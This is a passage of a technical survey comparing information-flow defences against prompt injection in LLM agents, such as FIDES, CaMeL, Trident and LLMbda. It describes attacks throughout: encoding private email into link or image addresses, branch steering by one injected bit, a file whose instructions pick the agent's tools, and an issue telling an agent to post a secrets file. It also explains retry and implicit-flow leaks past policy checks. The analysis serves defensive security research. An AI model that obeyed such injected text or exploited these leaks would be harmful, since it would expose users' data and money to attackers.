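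Costa and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope because, they say, the altered text does not change which actions the planner takes or disclose confidential data. They also do not count these attacks as real injections in their results. Ameur and colleagues likewise exclude harmful text sent to an authorized destination, and CaMeL's developers make misleading text an explicit non-goal, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, expect the exposure to grow as people act on more text that agents produce.

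Both reasons concern only the agent's behavior, not the user's. A false summary could persuade a user to pay a fraudulent invoice or to ask the agent to pay it. If the user asked the agent, every later policy check would treat the request as trusted.

Costa and colleagues suggest that the application use the text's existing label to mark untrusted passages on the screen or withhold them. In their trace of a travel task, the user asks about the reviews of a Paris hotel and wants a room if its rating is above 4. The planner writes the booking confirmation itself and puts the variable `#quarantined_llm-result-0#` where the summary of the reviews belongs. Ordinary code can insert the summary without another model query, so the application can mark exactly the passage that came from the reviews. In a simple agent, the model reads the reviews and writes the entire reply, so the untrusted label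 would have to cover all of it. Costa and colleagues did not test whether users notice such marks or act differently because of them.

An application could instead show users only trusted text. Costa and colleagues expect this to reduce usefulness significantly, but they give no measurement. Their classification of the AgentDojo tasks suggests how large the loss might be. In some tasks, the agent can follow a fixed sequence of tool calls but needs a quarantined model to process some of the text. These make up 90% of the travel tasks, 47.5% of the office tasks, 38.1% of the Slack tasks and 37.5% of the banking tasks. When that text is untrusted, so is the model's output, which is useful only if it reaches a tool argument or the user. Banning untrusted output from both places would probably rule out most of the travel tasks.

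### Links and images

Text shown to the user can also leak data. In his 2023 post, Willison describes an attack on an ordinary assistant that can search the user's email before he proposes the dual-LLM pattern. An injected instruction makes the assistant look for private messages and encode them in the address of a link. When the user clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the data. An image is worse because the user's software requests its address as soon as the reply is displayed, so no click is needed.

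Willison would therefore let an assistant show links only if they match approved address patterns on sites that will not expose the data to an attacker, even through server logs. He wants similarly tight control over image addresses. A model that might mix untrusted content with private data should generate no outbound links or images.

FIDES has a narrower rule for links. In policy P2*, Costa and colleagues extend the confidentiality check to also block any message or other write operation that contains an untrusted link. This covers what the agent sends through tools, but no policy checks the final reply, so an application would need to filter the reply's links separately, as Willison proposes. In the tests, an email or Slack message that failed P2* could also still be sent if the call passed P1*. If a user asked for a summary of recent emails to be sent to a colleague, an attacker's link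 in that summary could reach the colleague, because the call itself was trusted and would pass P1*.

Even if the assistant makes no forbidden call and displays no clickable link, the user can still leak data. Willison warns that injected text could persuade someone to copy a block of encoded private data and paste it into an attacker's website. He generally distrusts using language models to detect attacks, but he thinks a model that warns users about suspicious requests to copy and paste might help, since a false alarm would do little harm.

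Labels could narrow down when to show such a warning. The attack Willison describes requires one model to read private data and the attacker's text together, so its output would be both untrusted and confidential. An application that tracked these labels could warn about that combination without analyzing the wording. It would also warn about many harmless replies, such as a summary of a mailbox that contains both internal and outside messages.

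## Yes-or-no answers and fixed choices passed to the planner

In a data-dependent task, the planner may have to base a decision on untrusted text that it holds only as a variable. Several designs relax noninterference here by letting the quarantined model answer the planner's question with one of a small, fixed set of answers.

Willison made this exception in his original 2023 proposal, which lets the planner read the quarantined model's reply once ordinary code has confirmed that it is one of a fixed set of categories. An email that hijacks the quarantined model can change the category but cannot pass its own text to the planner.

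The check covers only the form of the answer. If an injected instruction makes the quarantined model classify a complaint as praise, the code accepts the answer because praise is a valid category, and passes it to the planner.

### The type lattice in FIDES

Costa and colleagues build the exception into their labels. Alongside its integrity and confidentiality, each piece of data can have a type, and the types form a lattice ordered by how much information a value can hold:

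bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A Boolean is a yes-or-no value, an enumeration is one choice from a list, and a string is free text of any length. The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. The two parts combine separately, so an untrusted Boolean combined with a trusted string gives an untrusted string.

The planner gets a typed answer by giving `query_llm` an output schema that specifies the permitted answers. Willison's controller would reject an invalid reply after the model produced it, whereas constrained decoding prevents the model from producing one.

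A policy can then treat a short answer more leniently than free text. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted, public emails has the label ((U, L), bool), where U stands for untrusted and L for low confidentiality. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept this label in a consequential action, because the untrusted text can contribute only one bit. A free-text answer from the same emails has the type string, and the policy would block it wherever the action needs trusted data. The Boolean keeps its untrusted label, and the downgrading happens in the policy, which makes an exception for the Boolean type.

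### The meeting request in five steps

Costa and colleagues use typed answers to solve the task of reading three emails and creating a calendar event if any contains a meeting request:

1. The planner calls `read_emails` and receives the variable `#read_emails_0`.
2. It calls `query_llm` on that variable, asks whether there is a meeting request and specifies a Boolean answer, which goes into `#query_llm_0`.
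3. It opens `#query_llm_0` with `inspect` and reads yes or no. At this point, untrusted text decides the next tool call: after a yes the planner continues to step 4, and after a no it stops.
4. It calls `query_llm` again to extract the event details into `#query_llm_1`.
5. It calls `set_event` with `#query_llm_1`.

The agent now gives the right result whether or not the mailbox contains a request, and the planner never reads a sentence from the emails. The plan still violates integrity noninterference. Under Costa and colleagues' informal policy P\*, a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. They acknowledge that the plan technically fails this policy too, because the planner's context contains an untrusted value after step 3. They propose a looser policy for this case because a Boolean on its own is unlikely to cause a prompt injection.

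That reasoning applies to the decision in step 3 but not to the event details in step 5, which are free text from the emails. The plan therefore also depends on the relaxation for untrusted tool arguments, and an outsider who triggers the event can choose its date and participants.

An outsider can also use the bit to prevent an event. The quarantined model reads all three emails in one query, so an instruction injected into one could make it answer no even when another contains a colleague's genuine request. By assigning the task, the user accepted that outsiders may propose meetings, but did not agree to let them suppress other people's proposals.

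The planner can also ask for a choice from a list of tasks. Costa and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This lets the agent handle a wider range of messages, but it lets the sender choose among the three actions, and forwarding could disclose the contents of an email.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the FIDES planner they tested because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, though many of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent. Their finding that no injection succeeded with policy checks on is therefore not evidence about policies that accept untrusted Booleans. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about adding FIDES to GitHub Copilot CLI and the Microsoft Agent Framework, still lists constrained decoding as future work.

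### Agents that pass only numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, developed a similar idea independently and tested it. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list, alone or in short arrays. They argue that none of these values can express a command. They built three agents for tasks that require decisions based on untrusted text, and compared each with an undefended version:

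| Agent | What the planner learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed, undefended and defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Times chosen from a fixed set of slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | The type of bug, the expected size of the fix and the places in the code to examine | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

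The shopping agent scores each review for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product, then takes the median for each measure. One hostile review can shift a median only slightly if the product has many reviews. The agent also receives the number of reviews, so it can allow for a small sample.

Bug fixing was harder to adapt to this form. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns file numbers, line numbers and categories. A second agent receives these values and a clean copy of the code, and writes three repair plans in plain language. A judge model that has read the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The final agent repairs the code using the chosen plan and the list of locations. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop of 23.3 percentage points to the importance of natural-language context in repairing real bugs.

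The zero attack rates apply to the attacks Jacob and colleagues tested. In the bug-fixing test, the injected text told the agent to create an unrelated file, and no combination of line numbers and bug categories can express that instruction. An attacker could instead supply false locations and send the agent to the wrong part of the code. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception, which they consider distinct from prompt injection.

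Jacob and colleagues rely mainly on the planner not reading numbers as instructions, whereas Costa and colleagues justify the lattice in FIDES by the small number of possible answers. Restricting an answer to integers does not by itself limit how much information it holds, because an integer of unlimited size can encode a text of any length. Jacob and colleagues also keep arrays short to prevent what they call decoding attacks, presumably ones in which the planner reconstructs text from a series of numbers.

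### Counting bits

One choice among *n* options has *n* possible outcomes and so carries at most log₂ *n* bits. That is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and three bits for a choice among eight categories. A series of *k* such choices has at most *n*ᵏ possible outcomes, which gives

log₂(*n*ᵏ) = *k* log₂ *n*.

If the questions have different numbers of possible answers, the total is the sum of the bits for each question. The bound still holds if the planner chooses later questions based on earlier answers, because each answer multiplies the number of possible histories by at most *n*. If the user's request, the trusted data and the models' random choices are fixed, and untrusted text reaches the planner only through these answers, an attacker who controls all of that text can make the planner follow at most *n*ᵏ different courses of action.

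Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million courses of action. A four-digit PIN can be revealed by 14 well-chosen yes-or-no answers, because it has only 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits.

The type lattice in FIDES cannot add up these bits. The least upper bound of two Booleans is also a Boolean, so a context with twenty yes-or-no answers has the same type as a context with one. A policy that accepts a Boolean because it carries only one bit would also accept the twentieth answer.

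*Trident* (2026) points out that FIDES keeps no budget across answers, and proposes a design that does. It separates the planner from the quarantined model, and gives a third model the job of writing policies from trusted inputs alone. Ordinary code, called the reference monitor, checks every model's output. An administrator sets an influence budget β, and the monitor deducts from it before the planner sees an answer:

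- a yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit;
- one of *k* categories costs log₂ *k* bits;
- a selection from *n* candidates, with "none" as a further option, costs log₂(*n* + 1) bits;
- a count from 0 to *N* costs log₂(*N* + 1) bits.

Free text does not count toward the first budget, β, because it stays in variables that the planner cannot open. A second budget, σ, covers signals that untrusted text can affect, such as whether a query or tool call failed. *Trident* gives a computer-checked proof that an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different observable runs if the trusted inputs, the user's approval decisions and all random choices stay fixed. An observable run includes the planner's tool calls but not the contents of variables, so a changed message body does not count as a different run. With both budgets at zero, only one run is possible, so the agent's plan satisfies noninterference.

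On 45 tasks, nearly all of which left part of the plan to untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence, depending on the model. Even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 different runs. The budgets in these tests were too high to stop anything, so the paper also used the recorded runs to estimate the effect of lower ones. It set each lower budget at the 95th percentile of what successful runs had used without an attack. These budgets would have reduced attack success by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points and task completion under attack by 1 to 5 points. The benefit was small, probably because an attack need not use more bits than an honest task, so a budget high enough for the task is usually high enough for the attack.

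### Endorsing only values on a list

Garby and colleagues write the exception into the agent's program as an explicit endorsement. In their example, an agent has a quarantined model assign an incoming email to one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The mail tool requires a trusted subject, so the program endorses the category. An attacker can change which category appears in the subject line but cannot write their own text there.

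An appendix describes a bounded form of endorsement that enforces the restriction to a short list. In simplified form, for a value *v*:

```
w = endorse(v)
if w is in the fixed list then return w
else return v
```

The function returns a trusted copy if the value is on the list. Otherwise, it returns the original, which is still untrusted, so any tool that requires trusted data will refuse it. The function must endorse the copy before checking it against the list because, in their language, a test on an untrusted value makes everything inside the resulting branch untrusted, including the output of an endorsement.

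The list must be fixed in advance, because if it could change while the agent runs, the number of choices would have no limit. Garby and colleagues expect each use to let through at most log₂ *n* bits for a list of *n* values, but leave a formal proof to future work. The function does not keep a total of the bits let through across uses, so it has the same gap as the type lattice.

Bounded endorsement works for yes-or-no verdicts and category tags, but not for account numbers or payment amounts. Garby and colleagues note that it would reject the endorsements their banking agent needs most. That agent instead relies on unrestricted endorsements that its planner writes in advance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the planner can ask the user to endorse data.

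### The harm one bit can do

Limiting the number of bits passed to the planner limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but not how harmful the worst one is. Even a yes-or-no answer can let the attacker choose the more harmful of two actions, which may be very harmful.

One agent might give each email one of eight tags, and another might pay a supplier once an email confirms delivery. A policy that accepted every Boolean and rejected every larger choice would block the tag, which carries up to three bits, and allow the payment, which depends on one bit. Yet a false tag puts an email in the wrong folder, while a false confirmation sends money for goods that never arrived.

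A run published in *Trident* shows the same mismatch. The user asks the agent to compare offers from two known suppliers and pay the cheaper one that can deliver by October 10. The more expensive offer contains an injected note naming a different bank account. For each offer, the planner asks for one yes-or-no answer on whether it can meet the deadline and keeps the other details in variables. No account number from the note can therefore reach the planner, which takes the correct account from the user's payment history.

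The run used 10.8 bits of influence. The number of records in the payment tool's reply accounted for six of them, but that reply arrived after the money had been sent. The answer about the cheaper offer used one bit. That offer promised delivery on October 14, so the correct answer was no, but a false yes would have made it the cheapest offer that seemed to qualify. The agent might then have paid a supplier that could not deliver on time. The paper acknowledges that even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits that action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this attack branch steering.

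Tests in *Trident* also suggest that restricting answers keeps injected text away from the planner more reliably than it prevents harmful actions. No planner received a piece of injected text longer than 46 characters. Even so, when the testers granted every approval request, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Of the 175 successes, 148 came from tasks in which untrusted text determined which actions to take, so the attacker's action looked like another thing the user wanted done. No attack succeeded when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

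Policies can limit the harm more directly than a bit budget can. In one example from *Trident*, the agent may make only one payment, of up to $5,000, to an account in the company's own vendor records. Unless the user approves another payment, a false answer can cost the company at most $5,000, paid to a vendor already on file.

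## Branches, loops and retries that depend on untrusted data

A planner that writes its whole program in advance does not need to read a yes-or-no answer, because the program can contain a branch for each case, as CaMeL's program for the meeting request does. The program's text is the same for every mailbox, but the emails still determine which lines run. In other programs, untrusted data can determine how often a loop repeats or whether the program fails. These are all implicit flows, so a system that labels only copied and computed values misses them.

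A monitor can track a branch by keeping a label for the current step. This program-counter label combines the labels of all the data that determined whether the step would run. When a program tests an untrusted answer, the label becomes untrusted for every line inside the branch, and so does anything those lines compute. In the meeting program, a call to a calendar tool that requires trusted arguments would then fail, even if the planner had written the date and title itself.

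The dual-LLM pattern has no labels, so it does not track whether branches, loops or retries depend on untrusted data. FIDES gives each tool call the context label but does not record the calls the planner skipped. CaMeL keeps a program-counter label but applies it only to lines that run. LLMbda, a small language that Garby and colleagues designed, also accounts for lines that do not run.

### Explicit secrecy

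FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016) to state exactly what taint trackers guarantee. Taint trackers mark secret or untrusted data and follow the marks as a program copies the data or computes with it, but they ignore branches.

To check a run for explicit secrecy, keep the steps that changed or output data, in the order they ran, and drop the tests that selected them. The remaining sequence must not reveal the secret. In the version that Costa and colleagues use, each run yields a function *g* that describes what its steps do to stored data. Take any two starting states, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that differ only in their secrets. The same steps must leave the same public data in both cases:

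*g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂),

where ≈ means that two states agree on all public data. Noninterference instead runs the whole program again from *d*₂. The second run may take a different path and so yield a different function, *g*′. The requirement is then

*g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*′(*d*₂).

Two short programs show the difference. Let *h* be a secret number:

```
if h = 0 then output 1 else output 2
if h = 0 then output h else output 0
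```

The first program reveals whether *h* is zero, so it violates noninterference. It satisfies explicit secrecy because neither `output 1` nor `output 2` involves *h*. The second program always outputs 0, so it reveals nothing, but it violates explicit secrecy because `output h` copies the secret. So neither property implies the other, although explicit secrecy is usually much easier to enforce.

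Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property than noninterference for FIDES because noninterference would rule out most publicly visible tool calls after a sensitive read. Suppose a planner reads a confidential file and then posts one of two public documents, depending on what the file contains. Anyone who sees the post learns one bit about the file. FIDES permits this leak because a public document stored in a variable keeps its public label whatever led the planner to choose it, so either document passes the confidentiality rule.

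Experience with conventional software gives this choice some support. Costa and colleagues cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones, as systems that accept the same compromise. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, found that light taint tracking was enough for most of the security problems they studied. Some privacy-related code needed what they call observable tracking, which also accounts for the branches a run enters but not those it skips. They found no evidence that tracking skipped branches would reveal further security problems. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *We are Family*, describe a range of options between taint tracking and full information-flow control that trade off how many leaks a system prevents against how many programs it allows.

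However, the JavaScript result may not carry over to agents. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe when an attacker writes the code and can choose which flows to exploit. An attacker does not write a FIDES agent's steps, but injected instructions in an opened variable can influence them. Only the policy checks then limit which steps the attacker can choose.

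The strength of explicit secrecy also depends on which parts of a system count as data. Schoepe and colleagues leave this choice to whoever applies the definition, but they suggest including every part that directly holds secrets and note that the property holds trivially if everything counts as control. Costa and colleagues count only the datastore that tools read and write as data, and treat the planner's conversation and variables as control. Taken literally, their definition allows a planner to read a secret and type it into a public message, because the message text is already a fixed part of the step when the comparison begins. The labels in FIDES would catch this leak, since text written by the planner carries the context label and the confidentiality rule checks that label, so FIDES can prevent more than its formal property requires. Garby and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy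 is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. An agent's conversation is an example, since the model can treat any text in it as an instruction.

Schoepe and colleagues point out that the definition also works for integrity if untrusted inputs take the place of secrets, but the guarantee Costa and colleagues state covers only confidentiality. FIDES checks actions against its policies only when the planner requests a tool call, so if an outsider's email persuades the planner not to send a warning, no check takes place.

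A blocked call can also reveal information. When FIDES refuses a call, it notifies the planner so that the planner can try something else. If the refusal depends on the label of a value that the planner cannot see, such as the list of people allowed to read a hidden email, the notice reveals something about that label.

### Gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL catches the simplest leak through a branch, in which a program tests a secret account balance and sends an email inside the branch. The program-counter label is secret when the mail tool runs, so CaMeL refuses the call. Garby and colleagues found that this protection fails if the branch changes a variable instead, because CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the assignment runs. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label and leaks the result of the test, as in Sabelfeld and Myers's example. A later step can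 then act on the variable's value, and the policy check will treat that step as independent of the secret.

The faulty assumption is that a monitor can label what a program does and ignore what it might have done. Garby and colleagues trace this problem to Fenton, who described it in 1974, and to Denning, who rewrote the example as conventional code in 1976.

An attacker who can only plant text in an email cannot write such a program, because CaMeL's planner writes the program before reading any email. The same gap could still weaken integrity in an ordinary plan. Suppose a program marks an invoice as acceptable, has the quarantined model check it for problems, and removes the mark if the model reports any. The invoice's author might get the model to report none. The line that removes the mark would never run, so the mark would still count as trusted. A payment that depended on the mark would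 appear to depend only on the planner's decision.

Retries create another leak. CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels inside a program, but an untracked Python loop outside the interpreter starts a new attempt after a failure. The policy check may block or allow an attempt depending on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems allow about one such bit to leak per run, but with unlimited retries, software that adapts each attempt to the earlier outcomes could extract an entire secret.

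Each new attempt also starts with clean labels, even though the planner wrote the new program after seeing errors from the previous one. As with the retries in f-secure, data that the planner never reads can affect its next plan by causing a failure. CaMeL censors error messages, which reduces this influence, but Garby and colleagues note that this gives no formal guarantee. CaMeL stops tracking information at the edge of the interpreter, although information continues to flow through the retry loop around it.

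CaMeL can also fail to track an explicit flow. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a string template, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. Agents often build messages, file names and search queries this way, so a policy that requires trusted arguments could accept text from an outsider. This gap is simple to fix, unlike the one with untaken branches, because the interpreter can give the string the combined label of everything inserted into it.

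Garby and colleagues illustrate the branch and retry leaks with a small constructed example. It shows that a CaMeL program can leak data in these ways, but not how often planners write such programs.

### A plan that follows instructions in a file

A program can also explicitly let untrusted data determine which tools it calls. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with its policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that carried out instructions from the file, with a separate instruction for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tools. Attacks succeeded this way in two test runs, one with each of the two models they tried. They had not expected this, because a plan written before the agent read the file should not have contained the calls the attacks needed.

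This case shows how little control-flow integrity can guarantee. The loop meets Peters-Gill and colleagues' requirement that untrusted data add no branches, but its existing branches already cover every tool. Although the planner never reads the file, the file's instructions determine which tools the planner's program calls and in what order. With the eleven banking tools, a file containing five instructions could produce 11⁵, or 161,051, different sequences of calls, not counting differences in their arguments.

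With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. FIDES also stops this task, because once its planner reads the file, the context label becomes untrusted and the policy blocks the transaction the user wanted to schedule. Costa and colleagues count this as an intended failure.

### Full tracking in LLMbda

LLMbda shows that an agent can track implicit flows fully. Its programs can hold conversations with a language model, run code that the model writes and call tools. Every value carries a label, and the conversation's label serves as the context label. Code from a model's reply runs with a program-counter label at least as restrictive as the conversation's label. After the model has read an outsider's email, it can still write any code, but everything that code computes is treated as untrusted.

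LLMbda handles untaken branches by halting some programs. Suppose a program has a public conversation with a model, tests a secret and sends another message only if the secret is true. Raising the conversation's label at that point would protect the secret when it is true. But when it is false, the program would skip the message and the conversation would stay public, so the missing message would reveal the secret. LLMbda therefore halts the program just before it sends the message. Garby and colleagues take this rule from work by Austin and Flanagan. The rule can halt harmless programs, such as one that never uses the conversation again.

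The main theorem establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It applies to any two starting points that look identical to an observer who may see only data with certain labels. Each starting point has a set of probabilities for the visible results, and any remaining probability belongs to runs that never finish. The theorem guarantees that a third set exists that is at least as high as both for every result and adds up to no more than 1. The two sets could therefore become equal if more runs finished.

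For example, suppose an agent can produce two visible results, A and B:

| | Result A | Result B | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one secret | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With another secret | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The higher probability for A is 0.6 and the higher one for B is 0.4. They add up to 1, so the two rows are compatible. If the first row were 0.7 and 0.2 instead, the higher values would add up to 1.1, and the agent would violate the theorem's condition. If every run finishes, the two rows must be identical. More generally, let *p* and *p*′ be the probabilities of not finishing, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences between the probabilities of each result. Then

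Δ ≤ (*p* + *p*′) / 2.

In the table, both sides equal 0.1, which is the largest difference the theorem allows for these rates of unfinished runs.

The proof uses a modified run of the program, which skips a computation and returns a dummy value as soon as the computation's label goes beyond what the observer may see. The modified run gives the same probabilities from both starting points because it never uses the data in which they differ. It also produces each visible result at least as often as either real run does, so its probabilities serve as the third set. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also used Lean to write the interpreter that runs their agents. The theorem also applies to programs that generate and run new code.

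A failed policy check stops an LLMbda program. The theorem ignores whether a run finishes, so it does not limit what an observer can learn from such a stop. A script outside LLMbda that restarted the agent after every blocked call would recreate CaMeL's retry leak. For the same reason, a program cannot safely catch an information-flow error and continue, as it could after an ordinary error.

The theorem does not cover external tools either, because Garby and colleagues assume that all data sources are part of the program. In their tests, each tool was a function written in LLMbda, and a translation layer passed in the simulated bank's data. A real bank or mail server would be outside the proof. Developers also have to label sources correctly and put suitable checks on the tools, since the theorem guarantees only that labels spread correctly once the sources are labeled.

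Even with full tracking, tasks that depend on untrusted data pose a dilemma. In the meeting program, testing the untrusted answer makes the calendar call untrusted, so the program must either endorse the answer before the branch or use a calendar tool that accepts untrusted calls. Endorsing the answer gives up the integrity guarantee for it, though a separate theorem shows that confidentiality still holds.

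The concern about restrictiveness also still applies to agents that choose each step after reading data. Garby and colleagues observe that a simple tool-calling agent could not use their protected mail tool for the reminder task, because everything the agent writes after reading the email is untrusted. Their own agent can use such tools because it writes its program before reading any real data.

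### Practicing on an artificial state

When the planner writes the program first, it needs error messages to correct the mistakes that model-written code often contains. If the agent tried its code on real data, an error could bring untrusted influence into the conversation. Every later program would then count as untrusted, and tools such as bank transfers would reject its calls. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids this by testing its code on an artificial state.

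1. The planner writes a program for the user's request.
2. Randori runs the program on a made-up bank account. Tools that would normally send money or change a password leave this account unchanged, and the file-reading tool always returns the same placeholder text.
3. If the program fails, Randori adds the error to the prompt and asks for a new program.
4. Once a program works or the attempts run out, the planner writes a final version in the same conversation, still without seeing real data.
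5. Randori runs the final version on the real account.

Everything the planner reads during practice is trusted, because outsiders wrote none of it. Untrusted text cannot cause a retry or influence an error message, so the final program starts with clean labels. Practicing also reduces the risk of repeated side effects, such as a duplicate payment when an agent restarts a program that failed halfway through on a real account.

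The artificial account lacks the real account's details, so a payment subject that the planner saw there probably does not exist in the user's account. The final instructions therefore tell the planner not to copy such text. The final program should instead have the quarantined model find the right record from a description. Randori does not test these changes before running the program on the real account.

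Practice also does not reveal plans that break a policy, because information-flow errors do not occur on the artificial state. Such a plan fails only when it runs on the real account, where Randori cannot use the error to write a better plan. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks during practice, so that the planner could correct these mistakes while its data is still trusted.

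## Choosing tools after reading untrusted text

Practicing on made-up data helps only if the planner can write its program in advance, which some tasks don't allow. An agent asked to do whatever a bug report requires can't list its steps, or even the possible branches, until it has read the report. Several designs therefore let the planner keep choosing tools after it reads untrusted text, and their policies restrict it only when it tries to use certain ones. An injected instruction can then redirect the agent, as in the simple agent loop, but only toward tools the policies allow.

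### The context label and `inspect`

Once a planner reads untrusted text, its context and all its later tool requests are labeled untrusted. In the simplest labeled planner that Costa and colleagues describe, the results of those requests are labeled untrusted too. For example, if the planner reads an outsider's email and then searches a trusted database, the search results are labeled untrusted.

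In FIDES, the planner doesn't read untrusted text until it opens an untrusted variable with `inspect`. In the published trace of the Paris hotel task, the planner opens a variable that contains only the word "true" and then books the room. That value came from untrusted hotel data, so opening the variable made the context untrusted. The tested policy for hotel bookings, P1\*, requires a trusted context and would block this booking, so the trace presumably shows a run with the policy checks off.

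An unnecessary read can also prevent the agent from taking a later action. In one Slack task that FIDES failed, the planner requested the list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. Costa and colleagues count this among the model's mistakes because the request made the context untrusted for no reason.

### Policies P\* and P\*\*

The context label restricts a tool only through that tool's policy. Under P1\*, the tool cannot be used at all in an untrusted context. P2\*, the confidentiality check, does not depend on whether the context is trusted. It requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data and that a message contains no untrusted link.

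Costa and colleagues combine the two checks in different ways. P\* allows a call that passes either check, while P\*\* allows only a call that passes both. (They also use the name P\* for the informal policy in their meeting example, but here it means the combined policy from their tests.)

| Context | Passes P2\* | P1\* | P\* | P\*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
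| Trusted | No | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Untrusted | Yes | Block | Allow | Block |
| Untrusted | No | Block | Block | Block |

When a disclosure fails P2\*, P\* allows it only in a trusted context. This follows robust declassification, the principle that an attacker must not be able to trigger a release of confidential data.

In the AgentDojo tests, P\* applied to the five tools that send an email, send a direct message, send a channel message, create a calendar event, or append text to a file. A planner that has read an outsider's text may still use these tools if the call passes P2\*, but it may not use the tools under P1\*, such as the one that sends money. P\*\* applied only to the tool that adds participants to an existing calendar event. An injected instruction therefore cannot make the planner add anyone to an existing meeting, but it can make the planner create a new event.

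An example from Microsoft's post on GitHub Copilot CLI shows what the confidentiality check catches. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who may not see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both, only people who may read both emails may read its reply:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

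If the emails count as untrusted, P\* blocks a reply to Marco. But if Priya had copied Marco on her email, he could read both emails, and P\* would allow the reply regardless of what led the planner to write it. An instruction hidden in either email could then determine what Alex's agent tells Marco.

P\* gives even less protection when the agent has read nothing confidential. Suppose the context contains only the user's request, which FIDES normally labels public, and a public web page. Anyone may read public data, so P\* lets the agent email any address as long as the message contains no untrusted link. Whoever wrote the page could choose both the recipient and the wording of a message sent in the user's name.

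Costa and colleagues accept some actions of this kind. AgentDojo scored 11 travel attacks and 7 Slack attacks as successful against the simple planner with policy checks on. Costa and colleagues counted none of them as real injections, partly because the policies permitted actions such as creating a calendar event with no participants or posting a Slack message that every member of the channel may read. They note that developers could tighten the policies to block these cases. Their count of zero therefore means that no injection got past a policy, and it excludes unwanted actions that the policies allow.

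Microsoft's sample rule for posting in Teams, its workplace chat program, resembles P\* but requires the user's approval where P\* would block the message. The sample does not check for links, although the same post suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels.

### Microsoft's issue-triage agent

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced a version of FIDES for its Agent Framework, a software library for building agents. Its main example is an agent that sorts issues, which are problem reports that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent has four tools:

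| Tool | Label on the result | Context the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | Untrusted; public if the code is public | No restriction in its definition |
| Read a file | Trusted, private | No restriction in its definition |
| Post a comment | None given | Public |
| Write a file | None given | Trusted |

By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the planner. The example switches this off, so the planner reads each issue in full. An attacker files an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents. Microsoft describes what happens if the model obeys:

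1. The agent reads the issue. The context becomes untrusted but stays public.
2. The planner follows the injected instruction and requests the file of secrets. The framework allows this, and the context becomes private as well.
3. The planner tries to post the secrets in a public comment. The framework blocks the call because the context is private, and asks the user whether to override the block.

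If the instruction had told the agent to change a file, the framework would have blocked that call because the context was untrusted.

The policy keeps the secrets from the public unless the user approves the comment. But the post also says that untrusted content "can't drive control flow", whether or not hiding is on. Step 2 contradicts this, because the attacker's text made the agent call a tool that the user's task did not need. With hiding off, the policies support the narrower claim that untrusted content cannot trigger a tool whose policy forbids calls in an untrusted context.

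The file read does little direct harm, since it changes nothing and discloses nothing outside the agent. Microsoft's Copilot post suggests that developers can always allow tools that only read from a closed set of sources. It suggests allowing tools that read from the open web only if all their arguments are public, because the request itself can carry data out. Even a harmless read can disrupt the agent's work, though, because once the file makes the context private, the agent needs approval to post any comment, including an honest answer to the bug report.

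The example is also inconsistent about the comment tool. Early in the post, Microsoft says that FIDES blocks comments while any untrusted content is in scope, but the sample code restricts the tool only by confidentiality. If the agent has read a public issue and nothing private, the context is untrusted but public, so the code allows a comment. An attacker could then dictate a public reply under the agent's name. The code could enforce the stricter rule by giving the comment tool the same restriction as the file-writing tool. But with hiding off, the agent would need approval for every reply to an issue, because it has to read the issue first.

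The `allow_untrusted_tools` setting adds to the uncertainty because the post doesn't explain what it does. The sample lists only the issue-reading tool under this setting. If the setting blocked unlisted tools from running in an untrusted context, the file read in step 2 would have failed.

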